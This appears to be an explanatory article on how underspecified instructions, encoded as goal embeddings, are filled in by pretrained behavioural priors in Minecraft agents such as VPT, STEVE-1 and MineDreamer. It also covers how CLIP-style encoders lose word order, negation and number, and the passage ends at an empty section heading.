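# Underspecified goal embeddings and how pretrained priors fill in what an instruction leaves open

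## What is a goal embedding, and what can it leave open?

A goal embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that an AI agent receives as its goal. One neural network produces the vector from a sentence, a picture or a short video clip. A second network, which controls the agent, takes the vector as input along with what the agent currently sees. Researchers use goal embeddings in video games and robotics, where an agent must turn a request such as "get some wood" into hundreds or thousands of small movements. A vector made from such a short request usually determines only part of what the agent will do. Much of the rest comes from habits the second network learned in training.

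This is easiest to observe in Minecraft, a video game in which players roam a world of blocks, cut down trees, mine ore and craft tools, with no fixed storyline or score to maximise. Unlike most domains, Minecraft also has a capable, well-studied agent that takes no goal, so researchers can examine how it behaves without one.

### Policies and their habits

The network that controls an agent is its policy. At each moment it takes the observations so far and gives a probability to every action the agent could take next, which researchers write as

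π(action | observations).

In Minecraft, the observations are the frames on the screen, and an action is a combination of key presses and mouse movement, chosen twenty times a second.

One way to obtain a policy is to copy people. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, researchers record human play and adjust the network until it gives high probability to what the players did. Formally, training minimises the sum, over all recorded moments, of

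−log π(action the player took | observations up to that moment).

The network learns how often people do each thing in each situation, and this formula has no term for their purpose. If nine in ten players who stand in front of a tree start hitting it, a network that copies them well will hit it about nine times in ten.

Several later Minecraft agents build on a policy called VPT, short for Video PreTraining. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a policy to imitate the play in ordinary web videos, which show the screen but not the keys pressed. To fill in the missing actions, they paid contractors to play while software recorded every key press and mouse movement, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a helper network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. Seeing the later frames makes this much easier than choosing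 an action, since a block that breaks in the next frame reveals which button was pressed. The helper network got 90.6% of key presses right on recordings it had not seen. The team then used it to label about 70,000 hours of video, filtered from roughly 270,000 hours found by searching for phrases like "minecraft survival for beginners", and trained VPT to imitate the labeled play.

In an hour in a fresh world, VPT chops down trees, saws logs into planks, hunts animals, eats berries and mushrooms, and takes items from village chests. It rarely makes a crafting table, the workbench needed to make most of the game's other tools, averaging 0.19 an hour against 5.44 for human contractors. A pretrained policy's behavioural prior is this distribution of actions, which it produces when it has no instruction. VPT's prior reflects its training footage. Baker and colleagues kept only footage of "survival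 mode", in which players start with nothing and have to gather everything, so most of what VPT had to copy was gathering. When they trained it further on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house, it made 213 times as many crafting tables.

VPT has no way to receive a request. "We cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks," Baker and colleagues wrote of their main models, although early experiments with video captions made them weakly steerable. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark that passes a written instruction to every Minecraft agent it runs, lists the instruction as unused for VPT.

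Researchers still use the method. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026) applies behavioural cloning to more than 8,300 hours of recorded play across many games. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 2,946 hours of VPT's videos to train a model that plans by generating video of what should happen next.

### Adding a goal

A goal-conditioned policy has one more input:

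π(action | observations, goal).

A goal is often a state of the world that the agent should reach, as *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes, but it can also be a sentence. In *Attacca*, Seo and Yoon (2026) give their Minecraft agent a picture with the target object marked, plus a label for what to do to the object. A goal embedding is a goal in the form of a vector.

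The policy with a goal and the policy without one stand in a simple relation, which *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) spells out for robots:

π(action | observations) = Σ π(action | observations, goal) × p(goal | observations),

where the sum runs over all the goals in the training data. In words, a policy without an instruction behaves like an average over everything people might have been trying to do in that situation, weighted by how likely each aim was. When the researchers removed the instruction from a robot policy and tested it on ten tasks that all share the same scene, it succeeded about 9% of the time, roughly what picking a task at random would give. In Minecraft the weights are presumably far from even. A player near a tree in the first minute of a survival game most likely wants wood.

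The vector itself comes from an encoder, a network that maps a sentence or a clip to a point in a space of, typically, several hundred dimensions. The mapping is an embedding, and its use lies in the comparisons it allows. The standard comparison is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which depends on the directions of the two vectors and ignores their lengths. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and score 1; (1, 2) and (−2, 1) are at right angles and score 0.

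Comparing a sentence with a picture requires representing both in the same space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) did this with CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million images with accompanying text. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image and its own text and lowers it for mismatched pairs. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang et al., 2022) did the same for Minecraft. Its model, MineCLIP, was trained on 640,000 short clips of web video, each paired with what the narrator was saying at the time, and its video encoder processes sixteen frames at once. The phrase "chop a tree" and a clip of someone chopping a tree should therefore have similar embeddings.

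*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) combined the two lines of work by fine-tuning VPT to take a MineCLIP vector as its goal. Goal embeddings are also used outside games. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a planner for a simulated pushing task that receives sentences such as "The red object is at the green zone", which are embedded and then converted into a target vector.

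Such a vector is poorly suited to representing a list of conditions. Nearness between vectors is a matter of degree and depends on what the training captions mentioned. The space has no dimensions set aside for quantities ("how many") or exclusions ("but not that one").

### What a request leaves open

Some of what a goal embedding leaves open was already open in the instruction before it was encoded, for more than one reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes three phenomena that people conflate in everyday speech. A word is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, as "bat" does. It is vague if it has borderline cases, as "bald" does, since nobody can name the number of hairs at which baldness begins. A phrase is underspecified if it is clear but leaves out a detail. If someone with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto says they will visit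 "one of my sisters", no word is ambiguous, but the listener still does not know which city.

The encyclopedia's other example is closer to the problems agents have. The sentence "I ordered filet mignon" doesn't specify whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw. A diner who gets it raw will protest that this is not what the order meant, but a customer at a butcher's shop won't.

Papers define "underspecified" differently. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, treat every ambiguous sentence as underspecified too, while *LHAW* (2026), on AI agents doing long tasks, uses the word only for requests that an agent cannot complete without obtaining missing information. For an agent that acts on a goal embedding, the useful definition falls between these two. An instruction is underspecified if several different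 outcomes satisfy it but the user would not accept them all equally. The agent can then proceed without asking and produce an outcome that the user finds less acceptable than another.

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, formally divide a task's constraints into explicit ones, which the user states, and implicit ones, which the user intends but does not state. An outcome is acceptable only if it meets both. They distinguish implicit constraints from indifference, where the user would be content with any of the options. They also allow for people who discover that they care about something only after seeing it done wrong.

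Take "get some wood", said to a Minecraft agent by a player who has a timber house with an oak beside the door. "Wood" is mildly ambiguous, since it could mean logs or the planks that players make from logs. "Some" is vague. One log is probably too few and two hundred too many, with no sharp line on the way. The rest is simply unstated:

- **Which tree?** The nearest one is the oak by the door. There are birches behind the hill.
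- **How much?** Enough for a tool handle and enough for a barn are very different errands.
- **With what tool?** Bare hands work, at about three seconds of steady hitting per log. An axe is faster and wears out.
- **What must be left standing?** The oak, perhaps. Certainly the house, whose log walls are also wood and also come apart into logs.

An agent told to gather wood could satisfy the instruction by taking three logs from a birch, stripping a hillside for forty, or dismantling the front wall of a house. One measure that Lifshitz and colleagues use for their agent is the largest number of logs in its inventory during an episode. This is a sensible test of whether the agent can gather wood, but it would give full credit for logs taken from the wall. Some gaps in an instruction are harmless. A player has no preference among thirty identical birches, so the instruction doesn't need to specify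 one.

But the agent cannot leave these matters open, because it has to walk up to a particular thing and start hitting it. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, describe the same problem for image generators. The prompt "a robot and its pet in a tree" does not mention the kind of pet, the camera angle or the style, but the picture has to have all of them, so something other than the prompt must supply them.

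### Three things that can come apart

When a user gives such an agent an instruction, the user's intent, the content of the goal embedding and the policy's behaviour can all differ. The user may intend conditions that the instruction leaves out, the encoder may drop conditions that the instruction states, and the policy may violate conditions that the embedding encodes.

Information theory puts a limit on how well the last can match the first. Wagner and colleagues note that a generated output can carry no more information about what the user had in mind than the user's words do. A goal embedding adds a link to the chain:

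I(intent; behaviour) ≤ I(intent; vector) ≤ I(intent; words),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality assumes that the policy has no other clue to this particular user's wishes. A half-built barn in view would be one. Without such clues a better policy can only guess better, and guessing can go a long way, since most people who ask for wood would rather keep their walls. But the guess then rests on what people usually do, and a player with unusual wishes gets the usual result.

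Suppose a player tells an agent to "get some wood", and it fells the oak by the door because its policy habitually goes to the nearest trunk. This is gap-filling, in which the behavioural prior settles something the instruction left open. If the player wanted that oak gone but didn't say so, the prior's role goes unnoticed. If the player had said "get some wood from the birches" and the agent had felled the oak out of the same habit, this would be override, in which the policy follows its behavioural prior against something the instruction stated. Override has two possible causes. The vector may have encoded "birches" without affecting the policy's behaviour, or the encoder may have produced nearly the same vector as for "get some wood", in which case the fault lies in the encoder.

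On video these episodes would look the same, so watching an agent fell the wrong tree cannot show which of them occurred.

To show that a policy's habits override an instruction, researchers have to request something the uninstructed policy would rarely do, and then count violations. An agent built on VPT that brings back wood when asked for wood shows very little, because VPT collects wood without being asked. Seo and Yoon use a suitable measure, counting an episode as a clean success only if the agent reaches its goal without interacting with any object of the wrong class. A violation proves override only if the agent was able to comply, since an agent asked for birch may collect oak because it cannot find a birch. Lifshitz and colleagues report override directly. They write that even with a goal as input, their policy often fails to follow the instruction and "simply acts according to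 its prior behavior", a problem they then try to reduce.

Researchers have to detect gap-filling by comparing distributions of outcomes, because every outcome in question satisfies the instruction and there are no violations to count. They could run the agent many times on "get some wood", record which trees it cuts down and how many logs it collects, and compare the results with episodes in which the same policy cuts down trees without an instruction. If the unstated details match, the prior is the first explanation to consider, but MineCLIP also learned from Minecraft videos, so its vector for "wood" may already lean towards the usual kind of tree. Training the policy on different footage while keeping the vector fixed would separate the two explanations. Data about the agent can't establish whether the user minds the result, so someone has to ask the user.

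## How does a sentence become a goal that a Minecraft agent can act on?

STEVE-1 uses three networks to turn a sentence into actions. MineCLIP's text encoder turns the sentence into a vector. A small network called the text-to-goal translator converts that vector into the kind MineCLIP would give a video clip. The policy, a fine-tuned VPT, takes the converted vector as its goal and plays the game. The three networks learned from different data, and each fills in some of what the sentence left open.

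### A design borrowed from an image generator

Lifshitz and colleagues took this design from unCLIP, the method behind OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) described in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*. Given a caption, unCLIP first generates a CLIP image embedding and then generates an image from the embedding. If x is the image, y the caption and z the image embedding, then

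p(x | y) = p(x, z | y) = p(z | y) × p(x | z, y).

The first equality holds because CLIP assigns exactly one embedding to each image, so mentioning z alongside x adds nothing. The second is the chain rule of probability. STEVE-1 replaces the image with behaviour:

p(behaviour | text) = p(goal embedding | text) × p(behaviour | goal embedding).

The last term differs from unCLIP's, whose image generator can receive the caption as well as the embedding. STEVE-1's policy never receives the text, so the equation is exact only if the text affects behaviour solely through the goal embedding. If the embedding does not capture "from the birches", the policy never gets that detail. This may have made little difference in practice. Ramesh and colleagues gave unCLIP's generator the caption in the hope that it would help where CLIP is weak, such as in matching attributes to the right objects, but found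 that it barely did.

Their system can also show what an embedding leaves open. They encoded a picture and then generated several new pictures from the same embedding. The new pictures all kept what the embedding had captured, such as the presence of a clock in a painting, but differed in what it had lost, such as the shape and orientation of objects. The generator filled in the lost details, much as STEVE-1's policy fills in routes, targets and tools.

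Converting a text embedding into an image embedding can help even though both lie in one space, because matching text and images are near each other but not at the same point, and a generator trained only on image embeddings handles text embeddings less well. Ramesh and colleagues measured this with FID, which scores how far generated images are from real ones, with lower scores being better. A generator trained only on image embeddings scored 16.55 when given text embeddings directly. A generator trained on text embeddings scored 9.16, and the two-stage system, which converts the text embedding first, scored 7.99. Lifshitz and colleagues ran a similar comparison in Minecraft. Their version with a translator could outperform two versions that took text embeddings directly, although only about 2% of the data available to those two had text labels.

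### Training the policy to reach clips

VPT processes each frame in two steps. An image network condenses the frame into a list of features, x, and a transformer takes the sequence of these lists and predicts the next action. STEVE-1 inserts the goal embedding z between the two steps:

x → x + Wz + b.

Fine-tuning sets the values of the new matrix W and vector b. While the goal stays the same, this step adds the same vector to every frame. It doesn't compare the goal with the frame, so the transformer has to connect the goal to the trunk on the left of the screen. Where to add the goal is an engineering choice. *CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025), which rebuilds STEVE-1 for a simpler two-dimensional game, adds it after the transformer because that performed better.

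To learn what the addition means, the policy needs recorded play with a goal attached to every moment. Nobody had labelled such recordings on any scale. Hindsight relabelling gets round this by treating whatever happened later in a recording as the goal that the player was pursuing. Lifshitz and colleagues use a variant that they call packed hindsight relabelling:

1. Take a stretch of 640 timesteps from a recording, which is 32 seconds of play.
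2. From the start, jump ahead by a random number of timesteps between 15 and 200 (from under a second to ten seconds) and mark that moment. Jump ahead again from there, and continue to the end of the stretch.
3. At each marked moment, run the last 16 frames through MineCLIP's video encoder to get an embedding.
4. Give every timestep the embedding of the next marked moment as its goal.
5. Fine-tune VPT to predict the action that the player took, given the frames so far and these goals.

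"Packed" means that several goals are fitted into one stretch of gameplay, which trains the policy to switch between them. The policy is trained with the behavioural cloning loss and takes the goals as an extra input.

Suppose a player walks past a birch to an oak and starts hitting it, and a marked moment falls just as the first log breaks. The goal is then a 0.8-second clip showing bark, a hand or an axe, and a block disappearing. In training, everything the player did since the last marked moment is treated as the way to reach that clip, including passing the birch. The clip can show the type of tree and the tool, but not which of a dozen oaks to choose, how to get there or what to leave standing. For those details, the policy learns what players tended to do on the way to similar clips.

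The training data doesn't teach the agent how much wood is enough. In the relabelled data, a goal always lies ahead, because the next goal replaces it once it has been reached. No example shows a player who already has what the goal depicts and stops. When a user types "get some wood", however, the same vector stays in place indefinitely, so we would expect the agent to behave as though the log-breaking clip were always still to come. This fits what Lifshitz and colleagues saw when they switched the goal from gathering logs to making planks partway through an episode. The agent kept gathering logs until the switch, so the amount depended on when the researchers changed the goal, not on the word "some".

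The recordings come from two sources. About 39 million frames show human contractors who had ten to twenty minutes to build a house or obtain a diamond pickaxe. Another 15 million show various versions of VPT playing without any instruction. The team switched between versions at random and occasionally spun the agent round so that the recordings would contain more abrupt changes of activity. Because VPT is STEVE-1's behavioural prior, more than a quarter of the data used to train STEVE-1 to pursue goals comes from that prior.

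The starting weights matter too. When trained on the same relabelled data from random initial weights, the agent learned to collect dirt fairly well but never learned to find and chop down trees. The best starting point was a VPT model that had also been trained with reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward). Fine-tuning cost $60 and took only about 1% as much computation as pretraining. It seems to have attached goals to skills that VPT mostly had already.

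Choosing goal moments at random is simple and covers a wide range of outcomes, but the player may not have been aiming for the chosen moment. In the game Park and colleagues used, a player can place a table, make a pickaxe and make a sword within three timesteps, so random marking may put all three tasks under one goal. They cut the recordings wherever the automatically generated caption changes and pick goals only within the resulting pieces. They also give more weight in training to timesteps where the policy without a goal predicts the player's action badly, since those are where knowing the goal can help. Lifshitz and colleagues found that performance fell when they raised the limit on how far ahead a goal could be from 200 timesteps (ten seconds) to 300 or 400, which they attribute to the weaker connection between early actions and a distant outcome. Their policy is therefore not trained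 on single goals that take longer than ten seconds.

### From a text vector to a video vector

So far no sentence has entered the training. The text-to-goal translator connects sentences to the clips that the policy can pursue. Many different clips fit "chop a tree", so the translator should not return the same vector every time. Lifshitz and colleagues use a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of small networks that represents this spread with a random code, c. During training, one network compresses a clip's video embedding v, together with its text embedding t, into a probability distribution over codes. The other network reconstructs v from a code and t. In standard notation, training minimises

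−E[log p(v | c, t)] + β × KL(q(c | v, t) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term penalises poor reconstructions, and the second, with a weight β of 0.001, penalises distributions of codes that differ from a standard bell curve. When the agent is in use, there is no clip to compress, so the system draws a code from the bell curve and the second network turns it into a goal embedding that suits the text.

The code has to carry whatever differs between clips with the same text, which might include whether the wood is oak or birch and whether the player uses an axe or a bare hand. To the extent that the code carries these details, a random draw settles them before the policy acts, so they are not left for the behavioural prior to fill in. How often each option is drawn depends on the translator's training pairs.

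The pairs required little human labelling. People wrote descriptions for 2,000 clips of 16 frames each, taken from random moments in the gameplay recordings, a total of 27 minutes of video. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, generated another 8,000 instructions without clips. For each of the 10,000 texts, the researchers searched part of the gameplay for the five clips whose MineCLIP embeddings were closest to the text's, which gave 50,000 further pairs. About 96% of the pairs were therefore matched by MineCLIP similarity rather than by a person. If the clips that score highest for "wood" mostly show oak, the translator will learn to treat a request for wood as a request for oak. With the automatic pairs added, the agent collected more dirt and seeds but slightly fewer logs, and it travelled slightly less far.

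A clip that seems to match an instruction can add requirements that the instruction never stated. Many of the mined clips showed a player hitting a block without breaking it. MineCLIP rated these as good matches, but when the policy received one as its goal, it avoided breaking blocks, which no instruction had asked it to do. This makes sense given the relabelling, because in a recording that ends with a cracked but intact block, the player has not broken it. The researchers fixed the problem by moving every mined clip eight timesteps later, by which time the block was usually gone.

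Lenzen, Raut and Melnik (2024) showed in *STEVE-Audio* that the translator can be replaced without changing the policy. They trained a new translator that turns sounds into MineCLIP video embeddings. With little effort spent on choosing prompts, the agent gathered more with sound goals than with text goals in five of six tasks, including eight times as much dirt. But placing a block of dirt sounds very much like digging one up, which gives the translator little to distinguish the two goals, and on placing tasks the sound-driven agent generally did far worse than the agent with text or video goals.

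STEVE-1's translator has a related limit, because the text is its only information about the task. A player in a birch forest and a player in a desert who both type "get some wood" get goals from the same distribution, and the goal may depict an oak that neither of them can see. The policy must then act on a goal that doesn't match the agent's surroundings. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest giving the translator information about those surroundings as one way to close the gap they observed between text goals and video goals.

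### Removing "dirt" and "dig"

With so few labelled clips, the translator might have memorised which clips go with which words. To check, Lifshitz and colleagues removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig", about 10% of them, and retrained the translator. The agent could still dig holes and collect dirt when asked. Performance dropped slightly on all tasks, including unrelated ones, and they attribute the drop to the smaller training set.

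The result suggests that the translator learns a general route from text vectors to video vectors and that most of the language understanding comes from MineCLIP. It doesn't show how the system would handle an entirely new concept, because MineCLIP had learned from narrated videos in which people dig and talk about dirt, and the policy's recordings still contained plenty of digging. The researchers' labels therefore hardly determine how the agent interprets "dig". If an instruction to dig doesn't specify how deep or where, the agent fills in those details based on web videos and recorded play.

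### Goals that depend on what the agent sees

*MineDreamer* (Zhou, Qin et al., 2024) keeps STEVE-1's policy but replaces the translator with one that uses the current view. An image generator, guided by a multimodal language model, uses the current frame and the instruction to produce a picture of what the agent might see a little later. Another conditional variational autoencoder combines the embeddings of the current frame, the imagined frame and the instruction into one goal embedding. The agent acts on this embedding, and the process repeats from the new frame.

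Over ten episodes per task, each lasting two and a half minutes, MineDreamer collected 1.4 times as many logs as STEVE-1 and 2.1 times as much dirt. It averaged 24.3 logs and 65.2 blocks of dirt, which puts STEVE-1 at roughly 17 and 31. When Zhou and colleagues generated the goal only once, at the start, MineDreamer collected 18.7 logs and 53.5 blocks of dirt. Updating the goal therefore accounted for most of the improvement in logs, but most of the improvement in dirt was already present with a single goal. All these figures have wide margins of error because there were only ten episodes per task. The two systems also differ in more than whether the goal is based on the agent's current view, because MineDreamer's image generator is much larger than STEVE-1's translator and learned from 500,000 examples.

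Using the current view does not always help. Zhou and colleagues also tried an agent that searched a library for the clip that best matched both the instruction and the current frame, and it sometimes did worse than STEVE-1. The clips it found still differed slightly from the agent's situation, and the policy followed them anyway.

A goal that fits the scene still leaves gaps to fill. The training examples for the image generator pair a current frame with a later one, around logged events such as a block breaking. When the examples only led up to the event, the generator did not learn to imagine doing the task again. After cutting the highest log of a tree, the agent would keep looking up instead of turning to the next tree. Zhou and colleagues added examples that start at the event and continue towards the next one. Given the instruction "Collect dirt", the agent collected 65.2 blocks with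 the full mixture, against 30.3 with the lead-up examples alone, from datasets of equal size. They count this as an improvement, which it is on a benchmark that rewards quantity. But the instruction doesn't specify an amount, so how much dirt the agent collected depended partly on the choice of training examples.

A more direct approach is to mark the target in the goal itself, as Seo and Yoon do with their pictures. These goals beat text and video goals on every task they tested, even with the same training data. Seo and Yoon attribute STEVE-1's weaker results to its limited ability to connect goals with particular objects. Marking the target specifies which tree to cut before the policy starts, as long as someone or something has marked the right one.

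Several systems from 2026 outside Minecraft use the current state without generating a picture. They use a world model, a network that predicts how the scene's embedding will change after a given action. A planner tests many action sequences in the model and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) present LAGO, in which the world model also predicts the goal. To predict a goal, the model takes the embeddings of the current scene and the sentence, along with a number between 0 and 1 for how far along the task the predicted scene should be. At every planning step, it predicts five new intermediate goals, using the numbers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

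LAGO learned these goals from 10,000 expert demonstrations, each paired with a sentence. In one test, a grid world called Kingdom, the agent must reach a place such as the left of a dragon. Stepping into water ends the attempt. The instruction does not mention water, but the demonstrations go around it, so the intermediate goals do too. At a distance of ten steps, LAGO succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 30% for a policy that copied the same demonstrations directly. But the copying policy did better when a robot arm had to move a cube over the longest distances. At the furthest distance, it succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 11% for LAGO.

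LAGO is trained to minimise the squared distance between the goal embedding it predicts and the one in the demonstration, so a vague instruction can lead it to average different goals. If half of the experts pass a lake on the left and half on the right, the average has the smallest expected error but may correspond to neither route. STEVE-1's translator can at least pick one route because it uses a random code. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* describes the underlying difficulty that a sentence specifies a set of acceptable end states, but the planner receives a single goal embedding.

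That system, too, predicts the goal from the current scene and the sentence. In a simulated arena, it moved a disc to the named zone in 84% of trials, compared with 100% when the planner received an image of the finished task. It still went to the named zone when that zone was swapped with one of a different colour, so it was not just heading for the usual place. It was much worse at pushing an object to a zone, succeeding in about 4% of trials on the medium and hard levels. Success rose to 25% when the researchers replaced the single sentence with three that described the stages, beginning with where the disc should stand before it pushes. The object and destination were unchanged, but the extra sentences supplied the method, which the original had left to the planner.

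*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares possible outcomes with the instruction directly, instead of predicting a goal state. It embeds the instruction together with the current frame, uses a world model to predict the outcome of each candidate movement, and carries out the movement whose outcome has the highest cosine similarity to the instruction. In a simulated test with pictures and coloured cubes, this solved 87% of 288 tasks whose instructions and images were not in the training data. The agent no longer has to turn a set of acceptable outcomes into one target, but it still has to choose among them, and if two outcomes satisfy the instruction equally well, a small difference in similarity decides between them. The candidates in that test were twelve movements retrieved from demonstrations, so the planner could only choose movements that had already been demonstrated.

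## What does a CLIP-style encoder lose from an instruction?

A CLIP-style encoder learns from batches of matched pairs, such as images and their captions. Write tᵢ for the vector of the i-th caption and vᵢ for the vector of its image. For each caption, training minimises

−log [ exp(cos(tᵢ, vᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(tᵢ, vⱼ) / τ) ],

where the sum runs over every image in the batch and τ, the temperature, sets how much small differences in similarity count. A second term does the same for each image over all the captions. In effect, training is a multiple-choice test. Given a caption, the encoder has to pick out its image from the others in the batch, and the reverse.

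A CLIP-style encoder can match captions to clips without representing the whole caption. Suppose a batch contains "chop a birch", "swim across a lake" and "open a chest". The word "chop" is enough to find the right clip. The kind of tree matters only if another clip in the batch shows someone chopping a different kind, and captions from the web rarely differ in just one detail.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, shuffled the words of the captions in two standard image-search datasets, turning "the grass is eating the horse" into "eating the grass horse the". Most of the vision-language models they tested still found the right images almost as often. A model can therefore do well in training while ignoring word order.

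Vectors made from pictures have the same limitation. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, trained a small language model to answer questions about a picture using only the picture's vector. Across seven embedding models, the answers scored between 28 and 33 out of 100, while a model that received the picture itself scored 84. The best score rose to 66 when the embedding model received both the question and the picture. One vector can hold a particular detail much more reliably if the encoder's input specifies which detail matters.

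A small example with invented numbers shows how this affects an instruction. Let each vector have three numbers: one for cutting wood, one for birch, and one for whatever trace a single changed word leaves. "Get wood, including birch" becomes (3, 2, 0) and "get wood, excluding birch" becomes (3, 2, 0.5). A clip of someone chopping a birch is (3, 2, 0), and a clip of someone chopping an oak is (3, 0, 0). The cosine similarities are:

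| Instruction | Birch clip | Oak clip |
|---|---|---|
| "Get wood, including birch" | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| "Get wood, excluding birch" | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The two instructions have a similarity of 0.99. A system looking for the clip nearest to "excluding birch" would pick the one in which a birch comes down.

### Word order, negation and number

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a benchmark, ARO, with more than 50,000 test cases. In its tests of relations and attributes, the model is given an image and two captions that use the same words in different arrangements, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Random guessing would score 50%. CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations, 61% on verbs and 62% on attributes. To improve this, they added shuffled captions to each training batch as wrong answers, so that word order helped to match images with captions. Koishigarina,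 Uselis and Oh (2025) later found, in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, that this training raised accuracy on relations from 63% to 81%.

Using a newer encoder does not by itself fix the problem. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports that SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, scores 46% on ARO's relations. For spatial relations, none of the models in that study kept more information than a bag of words (an unordered list of the caption's words).

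CLIP-style encoders handle negation worse. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, gave models a picture and four descriptions to choose from. On one photo collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description named something in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it said that something was absent, compared with 25% for random guessing. CLIP models with seven times as many parameters did no better, and neither did SigLIP.

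Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, argue that the trouble lies in using a single vector. In their simplified model, each concept has its own direction in the space. Take two images that both show a cat and differ only in that one also has a dog. For the text "a cat without a dog", the difference between their scores is

score(no dog) − score(dog) = −(dog in the image) × (dog in the text vector).

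The image without the dog scores higher only if the text vector has a negative dog component. But the images that match this caption contain no dog, so pulling the caption towards them does not push that component below zero. At best, the encoder learns to ignore dogs, and the two images score the same.

This argument covers only the part of the loss that pulls matching pairs together. The part that pushes mismatched pairs apart could in principle produce a negative amount if enough captions contained negation, but at most 0.7% of pretraining captions do, according to *Not Just What's There* (2026).

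In Kim and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning CLIP on millions of synthetic captions with negation raised its accuracy on one set of multiple-choice questions from 24% to 54%, but lowered its success in ordinary image search from 65% to 55%. Their own method leaves the encoder unchanged, checks each image separately for the unwanted object, and subtracts a penalty. They tested it on searches where many of the images contain both the wanted and the unwanted object, and measured how high the correct images ranked, with 100 being perfect. CLIP scored 63, CLIP with the unwanted concept removed from the text vector scored 73, and their method scored 83. STEVE-1's policy receives only a goal vector, so it has no step where such a check could be applied.

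CLIP-style encoders also represent numbers poorly. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) introduced a test with 540 images, 60 for each number from two to ten. In the replication *CountCLIP* (2024), a common version of CLIP scored 27.5% on this test, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine numbers. Web data contains few examples of larger numbers. The 2023 paper's search for suitable images found over 158,000 for "two" and around 100 for "ten".

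### Missing from the vector, or only unused?

A poor matching score may mean that the vectors lack the detail, or that they contain it in a form that cosine similarity does not capture.

Koishigarina and colleagues separated the two for attributes such as colour. They gave CLIP images of two objects, for example a red cube and a blue sphere, and it chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped 50% to 58% of the time. They then trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, to name the attribute of a given object. It was right at least 99% of the time from the caption's vector alone, on combinations it had not seen in training, and 95% to 99% of the time from the image's vector. Both vectors therefore contained the information about which object had which attribute.

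High classifier scores are weak evidence on their own that an encoder links attributes to objects. The researchers also trained encoders to record which attributes were present without linking them to objects, and a classifier still scored 85% on those text vectors. A more convincing result is that multiplying CLIP's text vectors by a single learned matrix raised its matching accuracy to 94–97%. The text and image encoders had both linked attributes to objects, but in different ways, and ordinary training had done little to align them.

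Some kinds of detail are easier to recover from the encoder than others. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) matched pieces of a caption to regions of the image instead of comparing a single vector for each. On a test where guessing gives 17%, this raised CLIP's score for colours from 2% to 76% without any retraining. Its score for quantities stayed at about 4%, so information about number may actually be missing. For spatial relations, *Readout Blindness* (2026) used encoders to locate the named objects in 412 images and checked their positions against the stated relation. The positions contradicted it 147 times with CLIP and 36 times with the newer SigLIP 2. SigLIP 2 therefore encodes position far better, although the usual similarity score misses much of that information. Both methods, however, rely on information about separate parts of the image,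 which an agent with a single goal vector doesn't get.

A policy may be able to use information in a goal vector that cosine similarity misses. STEVE-1 multiplies its goal vector by a learned matrix, which could in principle extract anything that a linear classifier can. But an instruction first passes through the text-to-goal translator, which learned mostly from clips matched to text by MineCLIP similarity. If that similarity doesn't reflect some detail, the mined clips will match the text on that detail only by chance, and the translator gets little training signal to preserve it. The goal vector could then lack a detail that the text vector contains.

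Researchers could check this by training the same kind of classifier to distinguish between "from the birches" and "from the oaks", once on text vectors and once on the translator's output. If only the classifier trained on text vectors worked, the translator would be losing the detail. If both worked and the agent still cut down oaks when birches were within reach, the problem would be in the policy, as it is in some robots that encode an instruction without using it.

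### The gap between text and images

STEVE-1 needs its translator because matching text and video vectors lie apart. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that text and images occupy separate regions of the embedding space in CLIP and similar models, and called this the modality gap. Even before training, each encoder's outputs fall within a different narrow cone, and contrastive training keeps the two cones apart.

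Later work disputes the cause of the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) found that a gap still appeared in an idealised case without the proposed causes, so it attributes the gap to contrastive training itself. Other work attributes it to captions that leave out much of what images show. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that narrowing the gap after training can make a model perform worse, so there is no easy fix. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as pronounced in many CLIP-style models.

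Unlike the losses above, the gap doesn't necessarily erase information. If every text vector were shifted by the same amount, the differences between instructions would remain.

### What MineCLIP adds

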